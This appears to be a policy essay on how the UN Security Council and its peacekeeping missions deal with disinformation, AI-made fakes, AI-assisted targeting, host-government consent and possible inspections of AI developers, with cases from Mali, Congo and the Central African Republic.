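*Building a digital army* (Global Issues, 2023) recounts that in 2019 MONUSCO raised concerns about calls on social media for violence against peacekeepers during an Ebola epidemic. The same year, the Council told the mission to prevent disinformation campaigns meant to undermine its credibility. The Council asked for reports on such campaigns in the Central African Republic in 2021, and in 2022 it told the missions in Mali and South Sudan to counter false information. According to Security Council Report, members recognized in a presidential statement that July that disinformation could affect a mission's credibility, the safety of its staff and the consent it depended on.

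Mission staff follow social media with commercial software, join local WhatsApp groups and listen to the radio, which is the main source of news in all three African countries Trithart studied. A UN tool called Unite Wave now analyses FM broadcasts in dozens of local languages. Correcting a false story can bring it to people who had never heard it, so staff usually answer only stories that have already spread widely. In Mali, the mission's radio station ran a weekly programme to correct false stories, *Le vrai du faux* ("True from False").

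Rumours that travel by word of mouth are much harder to track, and officials often take too long to approve a reply. Missions also depend on Meta, which owns Facebook. By 2022, Meta had written special rules for the Sahel and Congo against repeated false claims that might lead to physical harm. It consulted the mission in Mali about these rules but not the one in Congo, where past misconduct made it harder to assume that accusations were false. The rules did not cover most disinformation from government officials, which was a large gap in Mali.

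The UN Department of Peace Operations set up an Information Integrity Unit in 2023 and issued a policy for missions in December 2024. Miyashita and Sundelin report that in the department's 2025 staff survey, 68 per cent of the peacekeepers who responded said false information had a moderate to severe effect on their work, and 76 per cent said the same about their safety. The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't show how many attacks false stories caused. Trithart also found that some UN staff call any hostile opinion disinformation. A mission with orders to counter disinformation could therefore end up treating its critics as a threat.

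### The thin evidence on AI-made fakes

Publicly documented cases of AI-made material that endangered a UN mission are hard to find. ADF (2024), a magazine of the US military's Africa Command, reported that AI-made fakes frequently targeted peacekeepers. It then said that 70 per cent of peacekeepers had suffered serious disruption, but that figure came from a survey about all kinds of false information.

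The clearer examples concern politicians, and none was an attack on peacekeepers. According to the AI Incident Database, the fact-checking group PesaCheck examined a picture of Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, in an M23 uniform and found signs that it might be AI-generated. The BBC's *Deepfakes, celebrities, and fake news used to glorify the junta leader* (2025) reported that hundreds of AI-generated videos in 2025 glorified Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso, which borders Mali. In one, a fake Beyoncé climbs onto an armoured vehicle. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* judges another video, of a speech by Traoré, almost certainly false.

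People who wanted to harm a mission could do so without AI, by forging letters from its leaders and putting false captions on real photographs. In 2020 an online campaign in the Central African Republic falsely accused four UN staff members of trafficking weapons and called for violence against the mission. In early 2022 only about 10 per cent of Malians and 5 per cent of Congolese used social media, although these users included many influential people.

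AI could still make the problem worse. A forger who can cheaply imitate a commander's voice in a local language could reach radio listeners who never see a doctored photograph. Missions may also be failing to detect AI-made material, because their staff seldom have the time or training to work out whether AI produced a recording.

### AI-assisted targeting and the protection of civilians

Since 1999, the Council has had an agenda item on the protection of civilians in armed conflict. It covers wars whether or not they have a UN mission, so members can use it to discuss how armies choose targets.

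In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike, and that the system was wrong in about one case in ten, which would mean some 3,700 wrong names. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. Reporters have also described Ukrainian drone pilots turning to AI to gain an advantage over Russia.

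In an earlier case, the Council's own experts reported in 2021 that drones or autonomous weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces retreating in Libya in 2020. The experts said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not establish how much control people had over each attack.

Some governments argue that AI could make strikes more precise and spare civilians. Secretary-General António Guterres accepted in his 2025 report on protecting civilians that AI could help armies anticipate harm, but he also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the Council that earlier promises of more humane weapons had not come true. Much depends on whether commanders use the time AI saves them to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

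In 2023 Guterres asked states to agree on a treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate other autonomous weapons. In November 2026 about 100 countries tried and failed to start formal negotiations in Geneva, UN News reported. A week later Guterres repeated his request to the Council and said AI must not become "a convenient alibi" for avoiding responsibility, according to Xinhua.

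The Council itself has said very little about AI in war. When Security Council Report collected passages on technology from Council texts in March 2026, none of them contained the words "artificial intelligence". The nearest texts deal with other technologies or with the harm they can do:

| Council text | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Resolution 2098 (2013), on Congo | Surveillance drones to watch for arms smuggling |
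| Resolution 2573 (2021), on essential services in war | Attacks on civilian infrastructure, with no mention of cyber operations |
| Presidential statement on peacekeeping (August 2021) | Technology that helps missions protect civilians and themselves |
| Resolution 2686 (2023), on tolerance | Violence fuelled by falsehoods, including on social media, and incitement against peacekeepers |
| Resolution 2779 (2025), on South Sudan | False and falsified information about the mission, including on social media |

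Members could easily extend the last two to AI-made falsehoods, but adding targeting would be much harder. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* predicts that the permanent members developing military AI will resist rules on it, and finds that using AI to improve the Council's own peace operations is less disputed. On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal dialogue on such uses.

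### How a host government limits a mission

UN peacekeeping depends on three principles: the consent of the main parties, impartiality, and no use of force except in self-defence or in defence of the mandate. After the Council authorizes a mission, other countries volunteer troops, and the UN and the host government normally sign a status-of-forces agreement. The agreement covers matters such as the peacekeepers' freedom to move, their right to bring in equipment and whose courts can try them. The government still issues visas and clears flights, so it can stop much of a mission's work without asking the mission to leave.

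Under Chapter VII, the Council could legally send a force against a government's wishes, but few countries would offer soldiers if the local army might fight them. In August 2006 the Council authorized up to 17,300 UN troops for Darfur, in western Sudan, and invited the Sudanese government to consent. Sudan refused, and the force never deployed. Sudan later accepted a joint mission of the UN and the African Union, whose peacekeepers eventually served there.

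Consent also affects what a mission may observe. The UN proposed surveillance drones for Congo in December 2012, shortly after M23 captured Goma, and the next month the Council agreed that they could be used on a case-by-case basis. Congo's government had good reason to welcome them, because they would watch its border with Rwanda, which it accused of arming M23. Rwanda, then an elected Council member, objected at first and said Africa must not become a laboratory for foreign intelligence devices.

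A host government may accept drones that watch its enemies but object to drones that watch its own soldiers. In autumn 2022 Mali stopped clearing flights by the UN mission's German reconnaissance drones. In May 2023 the UN human rights office reported that Malian troops and foreign fighters had killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura the year before. Mali had refused to let the investigators visit Moura, so they relied partly on satellite images, and the government accused them of espionage.

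In 2021, China's representative told the Council that missions should consult host countries before using technology for reconnaissance and should not harm their "national, public and information security". AI makes this concern more serious. The mission in the Central African Republic is developing an AI agent to combine different kinds of information for its analysis. Such a tool could help peacekeepers predict an attack on a village, but it might also reveal where the government's own troops were and what they had done. Host governments could reasonably ask who would see the results and how long the UN would keep them.

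### The end of the mission in Mali

Mali's military rulers restricted MINUSMA for more than a year before they ended it. They expelled its spokesman in July 2022 and its human-rights chief in February 2023. On 16 June 2023, Foreign Minister Abdoulaye Diop told the Council that the mission had become part of the problem and asked for it to leave without delay. El-Ghassim Wane, the mission's head, told reporters that peacekeeping was nearly impossible without the host country's consent.

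The mission had a Chapter VII mandate, so the Council had the legal authority to keep it in the country. But on 30 June all fifteen members voted for resolution 2690, which ended the mandate that day and gave the mission until 31 December to withdraw. More than 12,000 uniformed personnel had to leave in six months. According to UN Peacekeeping, false stories about them multiplied during the withdrawal. In October, two senior UN officials asked to brief the Council in private about the difficulties of leaving.

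Mali's rulers resented the investigation of their army and had found another partner in Russia, and many Malians were disappointed that violence had spread during ten years of UN presence. These factors probably contributed more to the expulsion than disinformation did, but the false stories would have made the decision easier to defend at home. The Council's response also had a weakness, because members had asked the mission to counter disinformation that came partly from the government whose permission it needed.

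Congo's government also wanted its mission to go, and the peacekeepers left South Kivu province in 2024. M23's offensive then effectively shelved talks about further withdrawals, according to Global Issues' *Despite renewed conflict in eastern DR Congo, protection for civilians is paramount* (2025). The mission could stay, but the government's consent was of limited use where M23 was in control. Keita said in February 2025 that the occupation had "severely constrained" the protection of civilians, Global Issues' *DR Congo crisis* (2025) reports. A year later, her deputy told the Council about the growing use of attack drones and the jamming of GPS signals in cities, according to Africanews' *UN warns DRC conflict expanding, drone warfare threatens civilians* (2026).

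### Would a government consent to AI inspectors?

Governments have responded very differently when the UN needed their agreement.

| Case | Whose agreement mattered most | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola in 2014 | The three affected governments | Asked for help |
| Climate change in 2021 | The permanent members | Russia vetoed a text that would have sent nobody anywhere |
| The hacking of Georgia | Russia, whose officers were the suspects | Denied the accusation |
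| Congo's mineral trade | Governments in the region | Mostly ignored the experts' questions |
| The mission in Mali | The Malian government | Consented for ten years, then withdrew |
| Frontier AI | The United States and China | The United States rejects global governance; China has offered no inspections |

A government facing an epidemic usually benefits from foreign doctors and has little to hide from them. In June 2026, Bangladeshi peacekeepers set up a base in Mongbwalu, in eastern Congo, to protect people fighting a new Ebola outbreak, according to MONUSCO.

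A government that hosts a leading AI developer would see fewer benefits in an inspection. Foreign experts might leak trade secrets, discover military work, or conclude that the government had supervised the company badly. Most of the people the inspection protected might also live in other countries.

The comparison with an epidemic works better for a country that an AI agent has harmed. Its government might well invite foreign engineers, as the West African presidents invited doctors. The UN would need only that government's consent to examine the damaged computers. But as in the Medicare breach, investigators would also need the developer's records to understand the agent.

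Even a secretive great power may open up after a disaster. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. It then let the head of the IAEA visit within two weeks, and that August Soviet scientists described the accident in detail to foreign experts, although they blamed the operators and said too little about the reactor's faulty design. Still, by the end of September governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

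A serious AI accident might similarly persuade the United States or China to admit outsiders, though probably on its own terms. Secrecy would be easier to maintain than it was after Chernobyl in 1986, because an AI agent leaves no radiation that neighbouring countries could detect. An agreement on inspections would therefore be more useful before an accident than after one. The developer's home government would be more likely to accept such an agreement if inspectors could also examine laboratories in other countries.

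The Council used Chapter VII to override Iraq's refusal after the 1991 Gulf War, when it required the country to admit weapons inspectors. The inspectors found and destroyed a great deal of weaponry despite years of obstruction, but after they left in December 1998, Iraq kept them out for almost four years. When the Council imposed inspections, Iraq had just lost a war, was under severe sanctions and, unlike the United States or China, had no veto.

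The Council would have more legal power over a data centre in a country without a veto. American companies rent or build servers in many such countries, and the Council could order the host to admit inspectors. The United States could still veto the order to protect an American company, so this power would mainly matter for developers and server owners without a permanent member's support.

### Adding AI to one mandate at a time

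Mandates are probably the easiest place for the Council to mention AI. Nobody doubts that it may decide what its own missions do, and a paragraph about one country does not commit members to a general view of AI, just as the Lake Chad paragraph of 2017 did not commit them to one on climate. Delegations also get regular opportunities to propose such language when mandates are renewed. In November 2026, the Council unanimously renewed the mission in the Central African Republic for a year, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026).

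A useful mandate paragraph could ask the mission to look for AI-made falsehoods, save copies as evidence and report confirmed cases to the Council. It could also ask staff to contact AI developers, as they already contact Meta. If someone faked an order to attack civilians, the developer might be able to trace it to one of its accounts, unless the forger had used a model published for download. The mandate should also protect ordinary criticism of the mission, because host governments have used laws against false information to silence journalists.

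Missions could eventually do more than monitor. A 2024 study for the UN described how "digital blue helmets" could help a host government protect its networks and identify attackers. After an intrusion by an AI agent, such a team could quickly collect evidence in a country with few experts of its own. Some governments doubted that the idea was feasible, and the UN has little money for it.

Peacekeeping is also shrinking. The November resolution cut the maximum number of soldiers in the Central African Republic mission by 2,046, to 12,000, and asked the mission to keep working towards handing selected tasks to the government. In 2025 the Council decided to end the mission in Lebanon after December 2026. Each mission that closes leaves one fewer mandate that could mention AI.

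Ukraine and Gaza, where journalists have reported most about AI-assisted targeting, have no UN peacekeeping mission. Russia can veto any text about its war in Ukraine, and the United States has repeatedly used its veto to protect Israel. Members could still raise AI in debates on protecting civilians, but they would have no mission mandate to amend and no peacekeepers to report from the ground.

Mandates have even less influence on how companies develop frontier AI. A mission in Congo can report a fabricated video or help a town that an AI-guided drone has attacked, but it cannot examine how a company in California tests its agents.
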